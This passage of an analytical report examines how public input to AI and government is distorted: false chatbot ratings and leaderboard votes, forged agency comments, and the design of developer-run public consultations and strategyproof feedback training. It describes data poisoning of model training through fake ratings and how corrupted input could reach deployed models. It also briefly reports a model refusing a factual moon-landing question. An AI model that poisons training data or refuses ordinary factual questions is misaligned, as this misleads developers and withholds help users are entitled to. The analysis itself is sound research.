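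The attack should be harder to carry out on a commercial chatbot. The experiment assumed that the developer trains directly on the ratings and that the false ones reach the training data, but Meta filters and samples the rated conversations first. If a developer kept one rated conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need about 200,000 false ratings to get 200 into the training data. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test safeguards that companies may have. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone changing a commercial chatbot this way, but developers publish too little about their feedback data for outsiders to rule it out.

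### Defences, and the sincere people they can silence

The simplest defences make false votes more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as:

**cost = accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + preparation**

With no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the researchers put the total cost at about $440, which is for preparation. If each account were limited to 50 requests, an attack needing 206,000 requests would take 4,120 accounts. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious users, and after working with the researchers it was adding logins and more bot tests. These measures don't depend on a person's opinions, although having to log in may lead some people to stop voting or to vote differently.

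Outlier detection is riskier because it judges people by their opinions. Huang and colleagues propose flagging users whose votes would have less than a 1% chance of coming from a typical voter. Even if everyone were sincere and typical, that would flag about 10,000 people in a million. People with unusual tastes would be much more likely to be flagged.

Suppose 90% of users prefer model A to model B, while the other 10% always prefer B. Someone in the minority who sees the pair three times will vote for B each time. The test treats the votes as independent, so it calculates a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and flags the user as suspicious, even though one user in ten would vote that way. Attackers can avoid suspicion by copying the published ranking in most of their votes.

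Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite. Their strictest filter removed any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, which under the rating formula means a model more than 147 points behind its opponent. The rigged models still rose six or seven places. If 25% of people sincerely preferred the weaker model, the filter would also delete all their votes, and the favourite would appear to win every time.

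A site could instead give less weight to voters it considers unreliable. If it measures reliability by agreement with the majority, it will again penalise dissent. Halving the weight of a 10% minority would reduce its share of the result to about 5%. A fairer test would be to show people the same two answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and check whether they make the same choice. That would catch careless voters whatever their opinions, but a determined attacker would pass.

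Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping requests by language or subject and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one area can't decide the ranking. This would also give speakers of less common languages more influence. But small groups are easy to manipulate. If Hungarian speakers had cast only 20 votes on a pair of models, split evenly, ten false votes would give one model a two-to-one majority in that group.

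A site or developer can avoid some of this damage by calculating its results with and without the suspicious votes. If the two results agree, it doesn't need to delete anyone. If they differ, it can ask a random sample of the flagged users to verify their identity and explain their choices before deciding whether they are attackers or people with an unpopular opinion.

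## Public comments and letters to officials

People fake comments to government agencies because someone may count them, even though comments are not votes. People fake leaderboard ratings for much the same reason.

In the United States, a federal agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment, and respond to the significant points before making the rule final. Many state and local bodies do something similar. Comments are meant to give officials reasons and evidence they lack. One comment showing that a draft would accidentally outlaw hospital generators can change the rule, while 10,000 letters that only express opposition add very little. But elected politicians often make the decision, and they may treat the number of letters as a count of voters.

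### From copied letters to machine-written ones

The largest known fraud of this kind took place in 2017, without AI. The US Federal Communications Commission had invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fraudulent. A campaign funded by the broadband industry, which wanted repeal, produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who opposed repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

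Many of those comments were detectable because their text was copied. "There were very few unique messages," the political scientist Sarah Kreps said in Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. A language model can word every letter differently, which would make the letters harder to detect this way.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether anyone would notice public comments written by AI. Weiss had an early language model write comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted about 1,000 through the federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell a selection of them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew the comments, so the experiment can't show whether they would have affected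 the decision.

Kreps and Douglas Kriner tried the same thing on politicians in 2020, and described the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, which the researchers used to train GPT-3 to write more. One of the machine letters was written in the voice of a 15-year-old girl whose friend had become pregnant. The researchers sent human and machine letters to some 7,000 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply. Some replies were personal. The reply rates differed by only about two percentage points overall, and not at all on three of the six issues.

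A reply doesn't prove that a letter fooled or persuaded anybody, since an office can send a standard answer without considering who wrote the letter. Students wrote the human letters for the experiment, so neither those nor the machine-written ones came from constituents with concerns of their own. Offices treated both kinds of fake letter about equally, but the experiment can't show whether they would treat genuine letters differently.

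### The Southern California clean-air case

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to shift the region from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have faced sales targets for zero-emission furnaces and water heaters, rising to 90% by 2036, and a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, though most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

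Eight months later, a Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, would not say who had paid for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules.

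The campaign had already described its work proudly in a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said the goal was "real emails from real voters". CiviClick contacted over half a million people from its own database in two rounds, the second after the agency had amended its draft. The second round brought in three times as many emails as the first, so if the total was 20,000, the rounds produced about 5,000 and 15,000. Some people may have written in both rounds, so even if every email was genuine, as few as 15,000 people may have sent them. The paid campaign had picked these people because it expected them to object.

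The agency's staff had their own reasons for suspicion. One email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the people named. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it.

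The three denials are alarming, but they don't show how common false emails were. If the three people remembered correctly, the number of false emails among the 172 could be anywhere from 3, if everyone who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 170, if none of them had. Three of the five people who replied denied sending an email, but that rate is a poor estimate for the whole group, because people whose names were misused are probably more likely to reply than people who sent an email and forgot about it. The shared address could also be innocent, because a platform can send messages on behalf of people who have approved them. The agency said it could not reach a definitive conclusion.

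People who repeated the story made it sound more certain. The newspaper had written that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, but a coalition of California's cities and counties told legislators that a consultant had used it to generate all 20,000 emails and that "many" people had denied signing them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe.

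How much the emails affected the vote is just as uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but that was in an advertisement, and both the consultant and the software company had an interest in saying so. The board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, and more than 200 people spoke for or against the rules. Janet Nguyen, who voted no, objected to raising the price of household appliances. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails decided the outcome only if they swayed at least two members.

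In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate an alleged AI astroturf campaign (Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026)). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none of the five offices appears to have announced one since.

The officials' letter also covered a campaign against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," one of them said, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, counts at least 85 emails sent through an advocacy platform that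 the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for, so it is unclear whether it paid for the emails.

### AI-written text and false identity

The Bay Area campaigners say they did not use AI either, and the Los Angeles Times corrected a commentary that said they did (Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*). Whether AI was used matters less for judging the emails than the headlines suggest. A letter sent in the name of someone who never agreed to it is a forgery, whether the words came from a language model, a consultant or a template. A letter that a resident wrote with a chatbot's help can still be sincere, as can a survey answer written that way.

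False identity also caused the damage in other recent cases. Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In Ohio, regulators refused a permit for a 94-megawatt solar farm because of local opposition, although many of the comments against it seem to be fabricated, as Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*.

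The one attempt to measure AI text in federal comments found very little of it. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, from the think tank Technology Policy Institute, used the commercial detector Pangram to check all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings. One was about the move from old telephone networks to internet-based ones, and the other was about satellite licensing. The detector classified 131 comments as fully human, two as fully AI-generated and 11 as mixed. In a filing from the satellite company Embratel, it rated the sections on the company's own circumstances as human and much of the routine argument later on as AI, as one would expect if lawyers had used a chatbot for the standard parts.

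The post reporting these results is an example of honest machine writing, since it states at the top that Claude wrote it from a researcher's prompts.

The institute accepts that these were small proceedings, in which most comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. Organisers who wanted their campaign to look like a popular uprising would choose a different target. Detectors also miss some AI text, and they are unsuited to finding forgeries because they would pass any letter that a person wrote and signed with somebody else's name.

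Some letters are harder to judge than either forgeries or ordinary letters, because a real person holds the opinion but software does nearly all the work. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object, then writes the letter and a speech for the committee. Its founders built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting one application near their home. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that officials used to be able to tell how much people cared from the effort they made, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

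Cabaldon is right that an official can learn less from a letter that took ten seconds than from one that took an evening. But whether people can spend an evening on a letter also depends on how much free time they have. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the same article, points out that online commenting brought in people with shift work, disabilities or children to look after. Their silence when writing to an agency was hard did not show that they didn't care.

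### Who answers consultations on AI policy

In February 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. It received and published roughly 10,000 responses, including detailed proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and comments from thousands of individuals. The plan released that July set out the administration's own programme and did not tally what people had asked for. This is a legitimate way to use a consultation, but it lets any side claim that the respondents agreed with it.

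Counts of comments and letters are an unreliable measure of public opinion because of selection bias. If the public is evenly divided over a policy and people on one side are twice as likely to write in, two-thirds of the responses will come from that side. In that case, 10,000 letters will be about as good a guide to national opinion as a poll of nine people chosen at random.

In 2024 the British government asked how copyright law should apply to AI training. A year later it reported that 88% of those who used its online form wanted AI companies to be required to get a licence in every case, while 3% chose the government's preferred option. Writers, musicians and artists had an obvious reason to respond, and their organisations urged them to. The result is therefore good evidence that the people whose work was at stake rejected the plan, though not an estimate of British opinion as a whole.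 A government ought to know about such opposition before it legislates.

In May 2026, California invited every resident to take part in a consultation on AI through its Engaged California programme. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Participants also made specific suggestions, such as testing models for bias before release, which legislators can use regardless of who made them. The ranking of themes is a less reliable guide to public opinion because it depends on who chose to take part, but the governor's announcement presented it as what "Californians" want.

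Governments increasingly use AI to read the responses, as Canada's industry ministry did with its AI consultation. A summary of common themes tells officials what respondents talked about most. It serves the legal purpose of a comment process less well, because the most valuable comment may make a point that no one else makes. Even a model that rarely misfiles comments could misfile the one that exposes a mistake in the draft. In the United States, courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. Former federal officials have warned that the government's experiments with AI in rulemaking could lead courts to overturn its actions (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)).

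### Defences and the right to comment

Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Screening comments by their text would remove those from sincere people who used AI because they have a disability or need help with their English, and would let through forged letters written from a template.

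California's new law sets a better limit on the use of AI in public comments. Cabaldon introduced it in the week of the Los Angeles Times investigation, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. It also states that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

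The law's ban covers only impersonation that uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to the emails that prompted it, even if many were forged, although other laws on identity theft might. The law also lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that another California law requires AI developers to provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes those tools as being for audio, images and video, so they would not help agencies check emails.

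Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They asked how an official would decide that a comment came from a machine without questioning the person who sent it, and feared that an agency could dismiss inconvenient people as AI. California's open-meetings law lets people comment to local bodies under an alias, and a tenant criticising a landlord or an employee criticising an AI company may need one. Legislators answered part of the objection by adding the right to use AI for one's own comments. They left "ordinary participation" undefined, so a researcher who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 cities can't be sure that this counts.

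The Southern California agency is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. Full identity checks would stop most impersonation, but they would end anonymity and discourage people who fear a data leak. Hickler prefers to ask for only a small detail, such as a postcode, which helps officials set aside comments from outside the area but barely slows a forger who has bought a list of names and addresses. Another suggestion in Planning Magazine is to verify people and then let them comment anonymously, which would hide their identities from the public and their employers but not from the agency.

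An official can check the figures in an argument that a rule would cost too much, whoever wrote it. The writer's identity matters when a comment relies on personal experience or when someone proposes to count it. To count comments, an agency doesn't have to verify every sender. It could mail a random sample of the people named and send reminders until most had answered. If 10 out of 100 denied sending a comment, the false share would probably be between 5% and 18%. That result would be far more useful than three denials from five replies. Even then, the agency would know only how many of the comments were real. It would have to survey a random sample of residents to find out how many support the rule.

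## Public input commissioned by AI developers

When an AI developer asks the public how its models should behave, it usually recruits the participants itself, which makes the exercise harder to flood with submissions than an open government consultation. But the developer, or a partner it picks, decides whom to invite, what to ask, how to combine the answers and which results to act on. Each of these choices can change the outcome, even if nobody cheats.

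### Two exercises from 2023

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran one of the first public input exercises commissioned by an AI developer, OpenAI. CIP matched its 1,000 participants to the US population on age, gender, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). On a website, participants saw two statements at a time about making AI safe and picked the one they preferred. They could also add their own statements. Each statement's score depended on how often participants chose it.

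The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should understand AI systems and avoid over-relying on them. The bottom statement, with a score of 20, was a call to drop regulation and let AI "run wild". Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. In its written response, the company agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed related work, but named no specific change to a model.

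CIP's second exercise, with Anthropic, included training a model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles. During training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on possible rules for a chatbot, and could propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

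Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how the votes became a constitution. Software sorted participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the two levels of support:

**group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees**

Statements needed a score of at least 0.723, which meant 85% support in each group if both groups supported a statement equally. The team merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a small model on the result. It trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution, so any difference between the two models should come from the rules.

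The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' answers slightly less closely than the other model's did, by 2 or 3 percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their views.

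The two accounts differ on how harmless people found the models. Anthropic's announcement reports no significant difference, while Huang and colleagues report a 22-point rating gap that is barely statistically significant. They call the measure "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model people found less harmful. The gap is small either way, because under the usual rating formula a 22-point lead means winning 53% of comparisons.

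The trained model was an experiment, but the research also led Anthropic to add one principle to Claude's constitution, according to the company's 2024 model card for Claude 3. The principle encourages respect for disability rights.

### How OpenAI turned rankings into rules

In its August 2025 survey, OpenAI sought public input on the Model Spec, a document already in use. Earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, had informed some changes to the February 2025 version, although OpenAI said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

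For the August survey, the company wrote requests to which the best answer is a matter of opinion, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each came with four answers. A model wrote three of them to represent different views of what a good answer would be, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

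OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Researchers could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

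The company used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in them, proposed changes, and kept those that increased the ranker's agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response to a much larger survey.

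Proposals then went through internal review, where staff also considered planned product changes, safety policy and risks that the survey couldn't measure. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, describes three of the outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: allowed on any political subject, including a named politician or party, if it doesn't exploit the traits of a person or group |
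| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred until further research and safeguards |

The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing permission. OpenAI did not make the two larger changes, although it had already intended to allow erotica in some form.

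### Interviews with Claude's users

Anthropic has since asked much more open-ended questions. It tested an AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, then in December 2025 invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview. Over one week, 80,508 people took part. Claude asked a fixed list of questions, adapted its follow-ups to each answer, and then sorted the transcripts into categories. The results are counts of how many people Claude placed in each category, rather than votes by the participants.

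Anthropic reports that 67% of interviewees viewed AI positively overall. The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Anthropic interviewed only Claude users and asked about hopes before worries, and it acknowledges that both may have made the answers more positive.

The follow-up questions also affected the results. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, they named other things, such as more time with their families. Only 19% fell into the category for doing better work. The second answer may well be the deeper one, but a different interviewer could have produced a different ranking of hopes from the same people.

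The next step Anthropic announced was a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time, not a particular change to Claude's rules.

### Results that bend without fraud

Each exercise excluded some of the public from the start. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and OpenAI reported that the teams it had funded earlier to experiment with public input had trouble recruiting across the digital divide. Anthropic's constitution exercise admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In trial runs without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much weaker criterion than having read about it and discussed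 it. These exercises also recruited through survey companies or from users, so they have the weaknesses of volunteer samples.

The choice of questions limits what participants can object to. OpenAI based its requests on 12 principles in the Model Spec, so people could disagree with how a model applied those principles but could hardly raise subjects the document left out. In CIP's exercise, the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, though participants wrote all of the top five.

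CIP concluded that people "categorically reject" an unregulated approach to AI. But only three statements expressed concern about heavy-handed regulation, and one of them was the call to let AI run wild. A milder objection to regulation might have ranked higher. The statement that AI is dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" also ranked third from bottom, so participants may have been rejecting both extremes.

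Moderators can remove an opinion because the developer couldn't act on it. CIP deleted a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That made sense for an exercise meant to guide OpenAI's safety tests, but it means the results can't show how many people would have preferred no AI. In Anthropic's exercise, moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. AI agents can now send emails, so the same statement would raise a real question today.

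Merging duplicates also changes the result. Anthropic combined statements that expressed the same idea so that repetition wouldn't give the idea extra weight in training. It acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and that it wasn't sure it had chosen correctly.

### What happens to disagreement

Multiplying together the share of each group that supports a rule protects minorities, but it also gives them a veto. Suppose 95% of a 900-member group and half of a 100-member group agree with a rule. Its score is only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5), so it fails, even though it has 90.5% support overall and would easily pass under a simple majority vote.

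Rules on which the groups disagree are left out. Participants in Anthropic's exercise were divided over two statements, one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put personal liberty before collective welfare. Neither entered the constitution, so the developer's other training determined how the model would handle such conflicts. A constitution limited to rules that nearly everyone accepts gives no guidance on the subjects where people most want their own view to prevail.

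OpenAI's later work shows that averaging can remove conflicting views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) analysed criteria that participants in the August survey had rated from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They published a full set of about 15,000 criteria and a shorter set with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes criteria for both avoiding religious commentary and explaining the Islamic context. The shorter set includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter set often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

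They then tested the criteria on 982 people, some of whom had not taken part in the original survey. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers first averaged everyone's rankings, the scores matched the group's order for about 75% of the pairs. A developer that reports only the 75% figure would make people seem more united than they are.

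The scoring also gives a lot of influence to some participants who wrote their own criteria. In the full set, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants couldn't see one another's written criteria, so each had only one rating, from the person who wrote it. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2, or 10. A criterion written by one person, who rates it 10, has the same weight.

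Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Even a perfect way of combining answers may therefore capture views that soon change. Asking the same people the same questions again before rewriting a rule would help a developer separate settled views from temporary ones.

### Strategic answers

A participant who knows that the answers will influence a model may get a better result by exaggerating than by answering sincerely. CIP told people that its exercise would inform decisions at leading AI companies, and Anthropic's participants knew they were choosing rules for a chatbot, so both groups had some reason to exaggerate.

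Suppose five people rate how often a chatbot should share opinions on disputed subjects, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Their true views are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The developer can set the rule at the mean (the sum divided by five) or at the median (the middle answer).

| Situation | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| The last person exaggerates | 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
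| Everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them under the mean | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Two false participants join | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 10 | 6.4 | 6 |
| A different group, all honest | 4, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 6.4 | 4 |

The person who wants 7 can move the mean from 5 to 5.6, closer to their own view, by reporting 10. This doesn't move the median, because both 7 and 10 are above it. They could move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would push the rule further from what they want. Under the median, everyone therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as each person has one favourite point on the scale and likes a rule less the further it is from that point.

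When everyone exaggerates, the mean in this example returns to 5, but the answers make five moderate people look deeply divided. The median resists exaggeration by real participants, but adding false ones moves it from 5 to 6. It also doesn't reflect how far the minority's views are from the middle. In the last row, the median stays at 4 even though two of the five people want a 10.

Rankings are harder to protect against people misstating their preferences. Suppose three people rank four answers B, A, C, D and two people rank them A, B, C, D. B has the best average position (1.4, compared with 1.6 for A). If the two people who prefer A falsely rank B last (A, C, D, B), B's average worsens to 2.2 and A wins. Hitzig and colleagues used this averaging method to work out the crowd's preferred order in their test.

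In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers voting rules that always choose one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for ranking the options insincerely.

The example contains the main idea of one proof. The two voters ranked A above B on both their honest and dishonest ballots, but moving C and D changed the winner from B to A. To prevent this, the choice between A and B must not depend on where voters place the other options. Another result, Arrow's theorem, shows that with three or more options, any rule that meets this condition and respects unanimous preferences must follow a single voter.

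The theorem does not apply to the median, because the median assumes that preferences lie along one scale. It also does not apply to a simple majority vote between two options. CIP's participants saw only two statements at a time, but its scores combined many such votes. A participant could therefore help a favourite statement by voting against its strong rivals, even when they were paired with hopeless statements.

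The theorem proves only that manipulation is sometimes possible, and it may be rare or difficult. To make a rival answer lose by ranking it lower than they really would, participants have to guess how others will vote and how the developer will combine the rankings. Exaggerating on a scale from −10 to +10 requires no such knowledge. One team funded by OpenAI gave each person a limited number of voting tokens to spread across statements, so that backing one statement more strongly left fewer tokens for the others. This stops people from rating everything as extremely important, though they can still save their tokens for the closest contests.

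### Training methods that resist exaggeration

Strategic answers can affect training as well as written rules, because a developer can train a reward model directly on people's choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that existing methods are open to manipulation, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can move the trained model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group.

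They also proved that if a method always makes honesty each rater's best choice, then in the worst case it performs k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, it might deliver only a tenth of the benefit the group could have had. This is because a method that ignores exaggerated preferences must also ignore some that really are strong, which is similar to the last row of the table.

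The paper's own method gives slightly weaker protection. It estimates each rater's values separately, takes the median of those estimates, and trains the model cautiously where the data are inconclusive. The loss of accuracy shrinks as the numbers of raters and judgements grow, if the data cover the kinds of answers a good model would give. Collecting enough data would be demanding in practice, since participants in OpenAI's survey ranked answers to at most 20 requests each, which is little evidence for estimating one person's values.

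### Whether public input makes the rules legitimate

Supporters of these exercises argue that a fair procedure can make rules acceptable even to people who would have chosen different ones. Huang and colleagues call their method one possible step towards this, since every participant could vote and propose rules on equal terms. The exercise also improved the rules, as the public's constitution emphasised accessibility more than Anthropic's own, and the resulting model showed a particularly large reduction in bias about disability.

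However, treating 1,000 participants equally does not give anyone else a say. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, arguing that publishing its rules doesn't make a company accountable to the people they affect. For example, the current *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks Anthropic colleagues and outside reviewers for their contributions, but neither group has a mandate from the public. Yuval Shany also criticises Anthropic for not producing a version better suited to ordinary readers, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

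A harsher view is that public input gives cover to decisions a company has already made. Abiri writes that the 2026 constitution does not mention the 2023 exercise and that Anthropic's product side "ignored the evidence". That goes too far, because Anthropic did adopt a disability principle from the exercise for Claude 3. But Anthropic was free to adopt one principle and leave the rest, which supports Abiri's underlying complaint. OpenAI could also be accused of using public input as cover, since it clarified a rule it already had and held back the larger changes that many participants wanted.

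Another explanation for that record is that participants compared answers to one request at a time, without necessarily considering what would happen if millions of people received political messages written for them personally. LLMBase similarly says that people may not fully evaluate safety risks in a brief ranking exercise. OpenAI also published its data and its reasons for holding back, which a company looking only for cover would have little incentive to do. To answer the charge properly, a developer would have to state before the survey which decisions are open and what result would change them.

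Such cases are the best argument for leaving some decisions to experts. Experts can estimate whether allowing something would help someone run a manipulation campaign, but they have no special authority on how to weigh that risk against free expression.

Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority instead, perhaps with citizens helping to draft the rules. One of the article's examples is a dispute from February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri concludes that such limits should not depend on one chief executive's courage. But the dispute also shows that a government may want fewer limits than a company does, so it matters a lot whether a legislature or the department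 that wants to use the model sets them.

The public doesn't clearly favour any of these arrangements. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 71% wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%, and AI companies the least, at 15%. A developer can reasonably ask the public about a chatbot's tone or default approach to disputed subjects, but it has a much weaker case for making the final decision on rules about weapons, surveillance or political power.

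### How corrupted input could reach a deployed model

A false answer in one of these exercises has to pass through more stages than a thumbs-up that a developer feeds straight into training. It must first influence a proposed rule, which internal reviewers can read and reject, as they cannot do with the effect of a million clicks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that staff from several parts of the company approve the final changes, and it lists public feedback as one of several sources of updates.

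The first stage is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. About 1,000 people took part in OpenAI's survey, but only about 17 on average responded to each request. If 14 sincere people are split eight to six against an answer, three false participants can turn that into a nine-to-eight majority in favour. Random assignment would make it difficult to target a particular request, because with 986 requests and 20 shown to each person, an attacker would need about 150 false participants to expect three on that request. But someone who wants models to be more permissive about politics in general doesn't need to target a particular request, because the company looks for patterns across many of them.

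Careless participants who rank answers at random would weaken any real pattern of disagreement with the Model Spec, so OpenAI would be less likely to notice that a rule is unpopular. Chatbot-written explanations could do more harm. OpenAI used a language model to judge whether participants' explanations supported a proposed rule. If participants had asked a chatbot to write those explanations, OpenAI would have been measuring the chatbot's output instead of the participants' opinions.

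A corrupted change would most likely affect the model's defaults, or how it behaves when nobody has told it otherwise. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about its higher-level rules, which include the strict limits on dangerous help that users can't override. But even a small change to a default, such as how a chatbot describes a political dispute or how readily it writes campaign material, could reach hundreds of millions of people.

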